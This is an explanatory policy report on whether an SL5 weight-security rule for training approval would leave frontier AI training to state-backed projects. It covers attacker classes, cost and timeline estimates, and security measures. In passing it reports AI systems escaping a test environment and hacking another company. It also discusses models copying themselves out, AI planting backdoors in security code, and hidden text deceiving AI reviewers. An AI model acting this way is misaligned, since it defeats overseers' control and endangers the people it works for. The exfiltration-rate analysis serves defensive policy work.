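# Would requiring top-tier weight security confine frontier AI training to state-backed projects?

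## What top-tier weight security is and why a rule demanding it might exclude private developers

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. To train the model, a developer uses specialised chips to run huge quantities of text and other data through it, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model without its developer. Some proposals for governing AI would therefore require a developer to show that the weights will be safe from theft before beginning a frontier training run, meaning one intended to match or exceed the most capable existing models. Permission to begin, called a training approval, would come from a national regulator or an international body.

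Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale used in most of this debate, means protecting model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. No private developer has shown that it can provide this protection, so requiring it might exclude every developer without government support. The confinement claim is that making SL5 a condition of training approval would leave only state-backed projects able to train frontier models. A project is state-backed if it depends on a government for money, facilities, legal powers or ownership, so the term covers much more than government laboratories.

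### What a thief gets

Model weights cost far less to use than to make. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose report on securing model weights supplied the SL scale, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the model before training. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, roughly four to every three words), so the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. Engineers can memorise the architecture, and the structure of the weights may reveal it anyway.

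A thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. Some run on the developer's own servers, such as request filters, user monitoring and the power to close an account, and these don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip these out and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. No one can recall a copied file. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

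### Why check security before training

Developers do much of their safety testing shortly before release. This timing suits products that endanger the people who buy them, but it does little about theft, since a thief can take an unreleased model.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, makes the point most fully. Withdrawing a model from public use ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks of internal use, but stopping a training run leaves the weights in storage, where somebody can still steal them. METR calls training "much less reversible" for this reason. A developer that discovers its defences are poor could still delete the weights, but it would have to write off the whole cost of the run, and deletion achieves nothing if somebody has already stolen a copy. METR compares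 this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before deployment, and wants the same duty for developers whose models could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns this reasoning into a procedure, borrowed mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. The procedure applies to any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Before the run, the developer files an application with five parts:

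- the model's design and training data
- a training timeline
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at various points in the run
- safety measures during training
- the security of every site involved

A board of officials and independent experts inspects and verifies these, and training may start only after it signs off. The more capable the model is forecast to be, the better defended its data centre must be, and the regulator could certify data centres in advance for models up to a given level. *Certified Safe* suggests defining those levels by the resources of the attackers that a site can withstand. The security requirement also covers places that hold staff credentials or the code used to interact with the model.

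This scheme sets a sliding scale of security, so SL5 would apply only if the regulator put it at the top of that scale and judged the model's forecast capabilities high enough. *Certified Safe* also accepts that an early version of the regime might check models only before release, with the check before training added once models become more attractive to thieves.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

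RAND based its scale on written sources and interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind them. It also sorts defences from SL1 to SL5, with each level matching the attacker class of the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to research secrets and kept RAND's attacker definitions.

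| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
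| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely stop most standard operations |
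| OC5, top-priority operations of the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: see below |

RAND describes the classes as points on a continuum, but the last step, from OC4 to OC5, brings ten times the people and a hundred times the money. OC5 operations are also much rarer. The top cyber nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states care about most. A developer at SL4 would therefore stop most of what foreign intelligence services do routinely. SL5 addresses the case where one of them decides that it must have a particular model. The budgets in the table understate the resources a state can use, since they count only spending on the single operation. RAND notes that states reuse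 tools they have already paid for, so each further attack costs far less than one built from scratch.

RAND's definition of SL5 is looser than the name suggests. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the top institutions, whereas a system at any of the four lower levels "can likely" do its job. SL5 therefore requires only a plausible case that the system would stop most of these operations, though a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system stops four such operations in five and faces five over its lifetime. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

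Others have tightened the wording. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, redefines the top level as a 95 per cent chance of defeating an OC5 attempt to steal the weights in under two months. On the same assumption of five independent attempts, that gives about a 77 per cent chance of keeping the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written for a cross-industry task force, drops both "claimed" and "most", so its SL5 system is one that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations. It also extends protection to research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and covers sabotage as well as theft. A regulator writing "SL5" into a rule would have to specify which definition it meant, because a developer might meet one and fail another.

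The rule would also have to choose between requiring an outcome and requiring a checklist of measures. RAND publishes a benchmark for each level, which is its estimate of the minimum measures needed. The SL5 benchmark includes an air gap (complete separation of the weights' storage network from all outside networks) and eight independent layers of security. Inspectors can verify a list like that, but RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts also disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Testing the outcome directly is even harder. RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so the lack of a known breach is weak evidence that the weights are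 secure.

### The confinement claim, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Training approval requires SL5.
2. No private developer has SL5 or can get it soon.
3. Some of the missing parts need powers that only a state has.
4. State projects can meet SL5.
5. The approving body neither waives nor delays the requirement.

Conclusion: only state-backed projects carry out frontier training runs.

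The conclusion that only state-backed projects would train frontier models assumes both that the rule would shut out private developers and that state-backed projects would continue. If the approving body approved no frontier runs at all, the result would be a general halt. A milder outcome is an advantage for large incumbents, in which private companies still win approvals, but only the few that can afford to comply. People arguing in public tend to complain that a strict rule would "end private AI" without distinguishing these three outcomes, which differ greatly in who ends up holding the technology.

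The argument that private developers would be excluded depends on approval requiring SL5. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises policymakers to begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and to write more detailed rules as knowledge improves, because many safety practices are still new and regulators know less than developers do. Under such a principle, private developers could keep training at lower levels of security, but the best-resourced states would still have a fair chance of stealing the resulting models. A sliding scale like the one in *Certified Safe* offers private developers less relief than it first seems to, because frontier runs by definition have the highest forecast capabilities and so would be the first required to meet SL5.

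The second premise is well supported for now. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers still falls short of it. The institute thinks it likely that, on the default path, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The "soon" in the premise is less well supported. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be in a position to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. If they succeed and companies can do the work themselves, the rule would favor incumbents. RAND finds that cost and effort rise steeply with each level, and *Certified Safe* warns that even an ordinary approval process could be prohibitive for small or new firms without subsidies.

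How long the rule would exclude private developers depends on whether top-tier security requires state powers. If it doesn't, the rule holds them back only until they have built what they lack. RAND expected that implementing all the SL5 measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community". The security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops mostly agreed that companies would need government help, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing pieces. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure, and leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough or whether companies will need classified contracts or new legal authority.

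These sources all describe government assistance, and a government can vet a company's employees without owning the company. Whether the rule would confine frontier training to state-backed projects therefore depends on what "state-backed" means. If it covers any project that depends on a government, then every developer that reaches SL5 with such help is state-backed, and the claim is almost true by definition. If it means that the government owns or runs the project, the claim does not follow from the evidence above.

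The fourth premise gets the least attention, and the evidence for the second counts against it. When RAND wrote that SL5 was not possible, it made no exception for governments. Its report addresses private AI organisations, so it does not settle what a government laboratory could do, and the expected help from the national security community suggests that states have some of the capabilities private developers lack. But RAND also lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches after investing heavily in security. If state projects cannot meet SL5 either, the rule would stop all frontier training instead of confining it to states. The same would happen if a government could meet the standard but did not want to train a frontier model.

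The argument would not need its fourth premise if the law exempted government projects from the approval process, as laws on security matters sometimes do. The rule would then confine frontier training to government projects even if none of them came near SL5, and the weights would be no safer from the attackers it was written to stop.

The remaining premise is that the approving body will hold firm. The closest precedent is a voluntary promise by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, whose old safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that some of the higher protections might be impossible without collective action and citing RAND's verdict on SL5 as an example (Anthropic, 2026). This is weak evidence about regulators,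 because part of Anthropic's reasoning was that a company that binds itself alone may fall behind its competitors, and a law would bind its domestic competitors too. But a law would not bind foreign competitors, so a regulator would feel much the same pressure from them. *Certified Safe*, which argues for approval before training, also insists that regulation must not slow American developers so much that the United States and its allies lose their lead.

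A regulator that relaxes the rule can grant waivers or give developers more time. Waivers would let selected private developers train with security below SL5. Large firms whose security staff the regulator already knows would be most likely to get them, which would again favor incumbents. Giving developers more time means phasing in the requirement, with the required security level rising at set dates, as models become more capable, or as milestones are completed. Private training would then continue for a while with weaker protection than the final rule requires.

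The three outcomes could also follow one another. If a firm SL5 rule with no exemptions had taken effect when RAND published its report, it would have begun as a general halt, since by RAND's account nobody could comply. It would have become confinement if a state-backed project met the standard first, and then an incumbent advantage once rich private developers met it without state help. In each phase, the rule would apply only to developers under the approving body's authority. A national rule would leave developers in other countries free to train, and any rule on new training runs would leave the weights of existing models with whatever protection they already have.

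## How far private developers are from that level, in years and money

How long a strict SL5 rule would keep private developers from training depends on how far below SL5 they are now and how much time and money the remaining work would take. The published evidence on both is mostly expert judgement, some of it quite informal.

### Where developers stand now

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", more for lack of products and facilities than for lack of science. RAND believed that off-the-shelf tools and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so someone would first have to develop several of the measures in its SL5 benchmark. But the benchmark excluded anything that needed new research or might prove infeasible. One missing product was a hardware security module for AI. An ordinary module is a sealed device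 that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights and release only the model's answers.

Part of that verdict is now out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that run finished models, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into separate parts, connects them with data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and uses mathematical proof to check the most sensitive components. It requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Fixed software suits a finished model, but engineers change their code constantly during training. The weights also exist from the first day of a training run, and a site like this would protect them only after training had finished elsewhere. To win approval for training,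 a developer would still need an equally secure place to train.

Most estimates put developers at around SL3, two levels short of SL5. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few might have been starting on SL4 measures and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard and deals regularly with the companies, but she called this her own estimate and said nobody states such figures publicly. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024 because roughly 1,000 of their employees could interact with model weights in their daily research. He thought Google might have reached SL3.

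*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. The difference from the older estimates may reflect a year of progress, or only a change in who was judging. The essay also identifies some SL4-style measures at Anthropic, which lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, but SL4 requires it to be enforced in hardware.

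Adopting a few SL4 measures doesn't bring a developer to SL4. Each of RAND's benchmarks includes everything in the levels below it, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If one copy of the weights is on a well-guarded server and another is on a laptop, a thief will take the copy on the laptop. Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, although she expected the practice to fade.

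The known breaches are consistent with an estimate of SL3 or slightly below, but they are not enough to confirm it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts published in February, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND's one or two earlier cases, which involved models from Meta and Mistral, were leaks rather than break-ins. However, *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including custom hardware designs, to benefit China. SL3 is meant to stop insiders like him, and the security field generally regards Google as one of its leaders.

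In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it the same day, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own core systems. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the model's weights, so the episode is weak evidence about how securely Anthropic stores them. It is better evidence about contractors, because one contractor's access was apparently enough for a group with far fewer resources than a crime syndicate to use the model.

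The second incident came from inside a developer. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that in July, OpenAI's own AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. No foreign state was involved, but a network that can't contain the developer's own models is unlikely to meet SL5. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as an insider threat. They argue that much of the defence against states also works against such a model, but their first draft leaves AI-specific measures for later versions.

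None of these assessments rests on an outside test of a developer's defences. RAND interviewed experts, Thiergart drew on her dealings with the companies, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* relies on public documents and press reports. The field has no agreed test either. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems as the seventh most important thing still to develop. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, as the paper discloses. Still, an approving body would need such a test to tell an SL5 applicant from an SL4 one.

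### Four estimates of the time needed

Published estimates of the time needed range from about one year to at least five. They differ partly because their authors disagree, but mostly because they are for different levels of effort and different endpoints.

| Source | Time | Effort assumed | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Priorities* | At least five years | Private investment with active support from national security agencies | SL5 achieved |
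| Nevo's plan for IFP | Two to three years | A national programme under White House leadership | The tools to move to SL5 quickly |
| Thiergart and colleagues | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | An industry task force, perhaps with government help | Developers able to switch SL5 on |
| Dean | About 12 months from SL3 | A top-priority government effort, aided by superhuman hacking AI | SL5 for model weights |

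*AI Security Priorities* gives the longest estimate, at least five years to reach SL5. By its estimate, private investment would bring a developer to SL3 in about one year and to SL4 in two or three, which leaves at least another two or three years for the step from SL4 to SL5. Counting from the paper's publication in July 2026, SL5 would arrive in mid-2031 at the earliest. A developer already at SL3 has done only the part of this work estimated to take about a year.

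Nevo's plan, which the think tank IFP published, has a much shorter timeline of two to three years, but that would give the United States only the option of SL5, meaning the tools to raise security rapidly if it becomes strategically necessary. The plan starts with a feasibility study, followed by small prototype sites that could run models but not carry out the main stage of training. Construction of full-scale facilities would follow successful prototypes, and Nevo gives no date for finishing it. Nevo is also listed first on RAND's 2024 report and was a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

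The task force's date is a target, not a forecast, and it may already have slipped a little. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart spoke of creating the option of SL5 within three years, preferably sooner, which would have meant by May 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, puts the activation time at three to six months.

Under a rule that requires SL5 before training, the developer would have to activate the measures, not just have the option to, and the approving body would have to check them. A developer that began activation as soon as the task force hit its target could be ready by mid-2028 if that happened at the start of 2028, or by mid-2030 if it happened at the end of 2029. These dates don't include the time needed for inspection.

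Dean's forecast is the fastest, and it is part of the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government discovers the theft within a month and steps in to help the developer. In that scenario, the leading American project rises from SL3 in December 2026 to SL5 in December 2027. China does slightly better because it has already gathered its AI effort into a single zone, while American data centres remain scattered.

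The 12-month estimate is based on surprisingly little evidence. In January 2025, ten participants in an online session considered what would happen if the US government discovered that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. They gave a 33 per cent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean cites that figure and settles on 12 months. But the question covers both whether the government would act and how quickly it could succeed, so a low answer may reflect doubts about politics rather than engineering. The same group gave a 41.5 per cent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's large data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure in his forecast because his scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement.

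An earlier poll, with a larger sample, has its own difficulties. Thirty people attended an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024, and 27 of them answered these questions:

| Statement, in shortened form | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will voluntarily and successfully implement SL5 unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government assists | 17 | 5 | 5 |
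| With AI security as the government's top defence priority and a budget above $100 billion, SL5 across a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The second statement matters most for the confinement claim, but it is a poor test of it. Dean reads the result as agreement that companies will probably need government assistance. However, the statement combines that assistance with a legal push, so someone who thought companies needed only the push could reasonably have agreed too. A training approval that required SL5 would supply the push. The confinement claim depends on whether a company under such a legal duty could succeed without government help, and nobody asked the participants that.

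The third result shows only that most participants thought six months was too short. Someone who expected the work to take eight months and someone who expected ten years would both have disagreed. The sample is also small. If the 27 participants had been a random sample of security professionals, the 63 per cent who agreed with the second statement would be consistent with a true figure of about 44 to 78 per cent. They weren't, since people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most of their profession. The answers are also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

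On the more cautious of these estimates, a private developer would not meet an SL5 requirement before mid-2031. On the task force's schedule, it might do so in 2028 if everything went well. Dean's 12-month timeline would be faster than both, but it starts only when a government makes the work its top priority. The developer would then have government support from the start, so it would be state-backed in the broad sense before it reached SL5.

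### What "tens of billions" would buy

Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". That is the cost of building entire AI data centres, not just securing them, in a project that would bring together chip manufacturers, cloud providers, frontier developers and several federal agencies. Nevo does not say how many facilities the money would pay for, how large they would be, or how much would go to security rather than to the buildings and computers that any developer would need.

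Ordinary frontier data centres cost similar amounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, or $125 billion a year. That money would pay for several sites. If there were ten of equal size, to take an illustrative number, each would cost $50 billion. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, says American data centre operators as a group plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI facilities. The largest developers would therefore spend roughly "tens of billions" on computing capacity with or without an SL5 rule.

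Developers need to know the extra cost of security, which Nevo's figure doesn't isolate. On a $50 billion site, security measures would cost $5 billion if they added a tenth to the bill and $25 billion if they added half. Either would be consistent with a total in the tens of billions.

The extra cost also depends on when a developer starts work on security. IAPS finds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, and that some work only if they are. Thiergart and colleagues agree, and devote their first draft to measures that developers must plan years ahead. For example, they call for AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or physically attacks the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement, because they rely on a separate processor for some of their protection and because the protections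 on commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. A developer that has filled a building with such chips might have to replace much of its most expensive equipment, and the upgrade could then cost nearly as much as a new site.

The draft describes a possible way around the chip problem. Developers could limit their existing chips to a small set of operations that they had verified could not leak data, alone or in combination. They would not have to wait for chip makers, but their software would be harder to write.

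The leading companies could probably raise the money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Companies of this size can borrow or sell shares to finance projects costing tens of billions of dollars. Smaller developers would find it much harder to raise that much.

Weak incentives have probably limited security spending more than a lack of money has. *AI Security Priorities* argues that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company paying for it. Nevo also shares Anthropic's worry about falling behind competitors. An SL5 rule would change both incentives, because companies would have to spend the money to be allowed to train, and so would their domestic rivals. Forecasts based on what companies do voluntarily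 may therefore underestimate what they would do under such a rule.

However, money would not remove the delay. Most of the Berkeley participants rejected a six-month timetable even when considering a government budget of more than $100 billion, well above Nevo's figure.

### The cost of working under SL5

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how researchers would work in a secure site. Every computer with access to the protected network, including those in a company's city offices, would sit in a "red zone", a sealed, normally windowless space with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices. Staff would enter through two interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort. A researcher with the second-highest clearance would need an escort with the highest one throughout the visit.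 Two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

The strictest controls would apply in the "weight enclaves", the parts of the network where software can directly access the weights. Training would take place there, as would interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and try again. The draft bans this inside an enclave, where every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the protected network, but the whole network would have no connection to the internet. All outside data would go through automated screening in a separate staging area, and a person would review anything it flagged.

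Limits on data leaving an enclave would affect how developers train. Dean assumes that a frontier model takes up 8 terabytes in December 2026. A thief could copy that much in two months at about 1.5 megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections, so a limit would have to be lower still to prevent the theft. A developer training one model across two sites would need to send updates between them, and a full set of updates contains roughly one number for every weight. At 1.5 megabytes a second, the sites could exchange one uncompressed set every two months, whereas conventional training combines updates at every step.

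Thiergart and colleagues would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical drives. They accept that this might make training across several sites infeasible, or at least require a very different approach, such as moving updates by courier once a day. They also list the security of long-distance connections as an open question, so a later draft could relax this requirement. Otherwise, a developer would have to fit its largest training runs into a single facility, and it would be harder to find a site with enough electricity.

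RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Based on Dean's figure of around 1,000 employees in late 2024, that cut would remove access from well over 90 per cent of them. The loss would be smaller if people could do most of their work through restricted interfaces, which let them use or study a model without being able to copy it. RAND thinks such interfaces could significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

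Security at this level would also burden staff. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes, where each person knows only a small part of the project, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to live beside a remote data centre. To address the second problem, the draft allows secure offices in places such as San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links. This is a sensible compromise, but each additional office is another site that attackers could target.

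An air-gapped network cannot serve customers over the internet, which matters more to a company than to a government laboratory. RAND's 2024 benchmark makes an exception for weights in commercial use but calls for more research on how to protect them at SL5, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether developers could offer their models to users at all at that level. Her task force designed its network for development, training and internal use because it expected the most valuable use of future models to be automating research inside the company. A developer that relies on subscriptions today could not wait for that to happen. It might have to keep its strongest models for internal use and sell weaker ones, or persuade the approving body to allow a less isolated system for customers.

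None of these works estimates how much SL5 would slow research overall. RAND reports that measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial in its top two levels, and that its experts differed widely on how large the harm would be. Most companies could tolerate a 10 per cent slowdown if their rivals bore it too, but a 50 per cent slowdown could make private frontier training unattractive even to a company that had passed every inspection.

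### Whether AI labour shortens the estimates

The people who made most of these estimates were thinking mainly about human engineers, but AI now does a large amount of engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes converting vulnerable old code into safer forms as one promising use of AI. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds a project to translate C programs into Rust to eliminate memory errors, which attackers often exploit to take control of a program.

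Nevo says a leading AI developer can have billions of lines of code. Suppose, for illustration, that one engineer supervising an AI could convert 50,000 lines a day. A billion lines would take that engineer about 55 years, but a hundred engineers working in parallel would need about seven months. A developer would not have to convert everything, since the draft SL5 standard allows only a minimum of software inside the weight enclaves. AI can also help write mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended, which a computer can then check. Software work that once looked likely to take years could plausibly take months.

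Faster software work would shorten the path to SL5 only if software were the slowest part. Suppose software and a new secure building each take three years, better chips take four, and all the work proceeds in parallel. If AI cuts the software time to six months, the developer still waits four years for the chips. These durations are illustrative, but Thiergart and colleagues do say that chip security features take years to develop, and that a company cannot gain influence over a chip maker's plans after the fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects coordinated effort to bring some improvements quickly, but secure supply chains and facilities to take years. AI may speed up chip design and construction planning somewhat, but it can do less to speed up pouring concrete or background checks that depend on interviews with references.

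Dean already assumes in his forecast of 12 months that AI will reach superhuman ability in cybersecurity during 2027, so shortening the forecast because AI is good at software would count AI's help twice.

AI labour could reduce the running costs more than the construction time. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need access. Dean expects automation and tighter controls to cut the number of employees with privileged access to a leading American developer's research secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later. The draft standard allows AI systems to run experiments in confined parts of the network, away from the weights.

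But the developer would then depend on the AI systems themselves. Dean notes that an AI asked to write security code could plant a backdoor for its own use, and that by the time it is far better than people at security, it may be writing most of that code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outsiders could also write malicious text or code to deceive AI systems that review software. They consider reliable detection of such material an unsolved research problem, and the available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft standard thus goes further than RAND's 2024 benchmark, which avoided measures that depended on new research. A developer under the draft standard could finish every building on schedule and still have to wait for research with no known completion date.

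Attackers have AI too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay also cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight previously. Defenders can use AI to find flaws first, and Google's Big Sleep system reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to test changes, get them approved and install them on systems that must keep working.

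This affects the time estimates because SL5 is defined by the attacker it has to stop. An OC5 operation has a budget of up to $1 billion, which buys far more skilled hacking if AI can do the work. Dean expects that by August 2027 the leading American developer's AI could do as much hacking in one working day as a top team of 250 people. Measures that would have stopped most OC5 operations in 2024 may not do so in 2029, and a developer that spends those years working through RAND's original list could finish it after the approving body has had to add more measures.

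## Which requirements need the powers of a state

The third premise of the confinement claim is that SL5 includes some requirements only a state can meet. A developer with enough money and time can put up a shielded building or commission a better chip, but it can't look up a job applicant in an intelligence agency's files. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the best place to test this premise, because it breaks SL5 down into individual measures and notes where a government could do better than a company.

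The current version has 43 measures, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the rest of the standard on IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret data. As written, none of the 43 measures requires a government to take part. The company's own security chief approves the buildings, and the company issues its own clearances and protects its connections with commercially available encryption equipment. But Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this is enough against OC5 attackers, and in several places they name a government alternative that might be better.

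Whether a developer would need a state's help therefore depends on how the rule is worded. If approval required only the measures in the draft, a private developer could in principle qualify unaided. If it required evidence that the site would stop most OC5 operations, the developer might need the government alternatives and would need someone able to run a convincing test.

The draft has five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. The table sorts their main measures by who can supply them. Each measure in the last column is either optional or a stronger substitute for something a company can do itself.

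| Stream | A company can buy | A company can build with time | Needs a government's authority or secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pairs of commercial encryptors | Air-gapped network, weight enclaves, hardware limit on outgoing data | Encryptors that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified data |
| Physical | Interlocking doors, alarms, shielded racks | Sealed and shielded rooms | Official accreditation of the site |
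| Machine | Chips with partial protections | Chips that resist physical attack, software limited to verified operations | Some anti-tamper technology |
| Personnel | Background checks, interviews with referees | Internal clearances, monitoring, two-person rule | Government investigations, exemptions from employment law |
| Supply chain | Inspection and testing of components | Approved supplier lists, a staging area for outside data | Access to the Trusted Foundry programme for chips |

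### The air gap and the weight enclaves

Network security is mostly engineering, so a private developer can do nearly all of it. The weight enclaves, where software can use the weights directly, are inside a larger air-gapped network. Code and requests can enter an enclave and answers can come out, but hardware limits how fast data can leave.

The cap takes advantage of the difference in size between a model and its answers. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it holds even if a thief has taken over the software and nobody has noticed. They give no figure, so take an invented cap of 100 kilobytes a second and Dean's 8-terabyte model. A thief who used the entire allowance would need:

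8 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two and a half years

The thief could shorten this by compressing the weights, which often still work fairly well at a quarter of their original size. Stealing a copy that size would take under eight months. If a second enclave held the same model, a thief inside both could take half from each and finish in under four months. OC5 operations can last for years, so a cautious developer might choose a limit of 10 kilobytes a second instead. Even the compressed copy would then take more than six years to leave a single enclave.

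A lower cap also leaves less room for legitimate work. At 100 kilobytes a second, the enclave can send out about 8.6 gigabytes a day, or roughly two billion tokens of English text at four bytes each. That gives 1,000 researchers two million tokens each per day, which is plenty for most purposes, but 100 million customers would get only about 16 words each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by sending only the model's result, without its intermediate reasoning. They also acknowledge that the method fails if the outputs a developer needs are not much smaller than the weights.

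Research secrets are small enough to slip out of the enclave. One megabyte holds about 20,000 lines of code and would cross the boundary in ten seconds. Much of this knowledge is also outside the enclave already. RAND finds that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. An employee can carry an idea out in their head. A rule that covered research secrets as well as weights would therefore depend more on vetting people, which is where a government can help most.

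Because no network link may join two enclaves directly, a developer training one model at several sites would have to send its updates on encrypted drives. The drives can carry enough data. A courier who delivered one 8-terabyte set of updates a day would move an average of 93 megabytes a second, more than 900 times the cap in the example. The problem is the delay, because if a training step took ten seconds, two linked sites would normally combine their updates 8,640 times a day, and with the courier they could do so only once.

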